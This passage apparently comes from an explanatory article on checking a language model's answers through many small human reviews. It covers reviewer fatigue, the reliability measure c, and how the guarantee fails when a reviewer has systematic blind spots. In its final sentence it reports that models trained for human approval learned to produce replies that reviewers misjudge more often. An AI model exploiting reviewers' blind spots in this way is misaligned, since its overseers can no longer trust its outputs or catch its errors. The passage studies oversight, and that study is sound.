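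More checks may also make the reviewer less reliable. Zhang and colleagues model reliability as depending on the effort put into a check, its difficulty and the reviewer's expertise, and they account for fatigue by limiting the number of checks. If total effort is fixed, each added check leaves less for the others. Suppose the chance that a true claim passes a check starts at 97% and falls by one percentage point with each check. Seven checks would then accept 65% of true claims, compared with 81% if the chance stayed at 97%. If fatigue also makes the reviewer more lenient, so that a false claim passes each check 65% of the time instead of 50%, seven checks would accept 4.9% of false claims instead of 0.8%.

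Smaller checks can still be worthwhile if they are sufficiently easier than one large check. In one example with assumed levels of difficulty, five random checks of a matrix product met both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. No people took part in the study. Its simulations used a second language model as the reviewer, so they don't show what values of c human reviewers would achieve.

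The value of c also has to hold for every check, whatever the model has just replied. An organizer who misreads one time in ten at random can satisfy this condition with a c of 90%. But if an organizer always overlooks sessions that run past midnight, c is zero for any check that concerns one, so the condition fails even if such sessions are rare. The proof then gives no protection, and a conflict between two late sessions would pass every time.

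A developer who measured c on a model's ordinary replies could also overestimate it, because a model trained for human approval may learn to give replies that reviewers misjudge more often, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues' models did.
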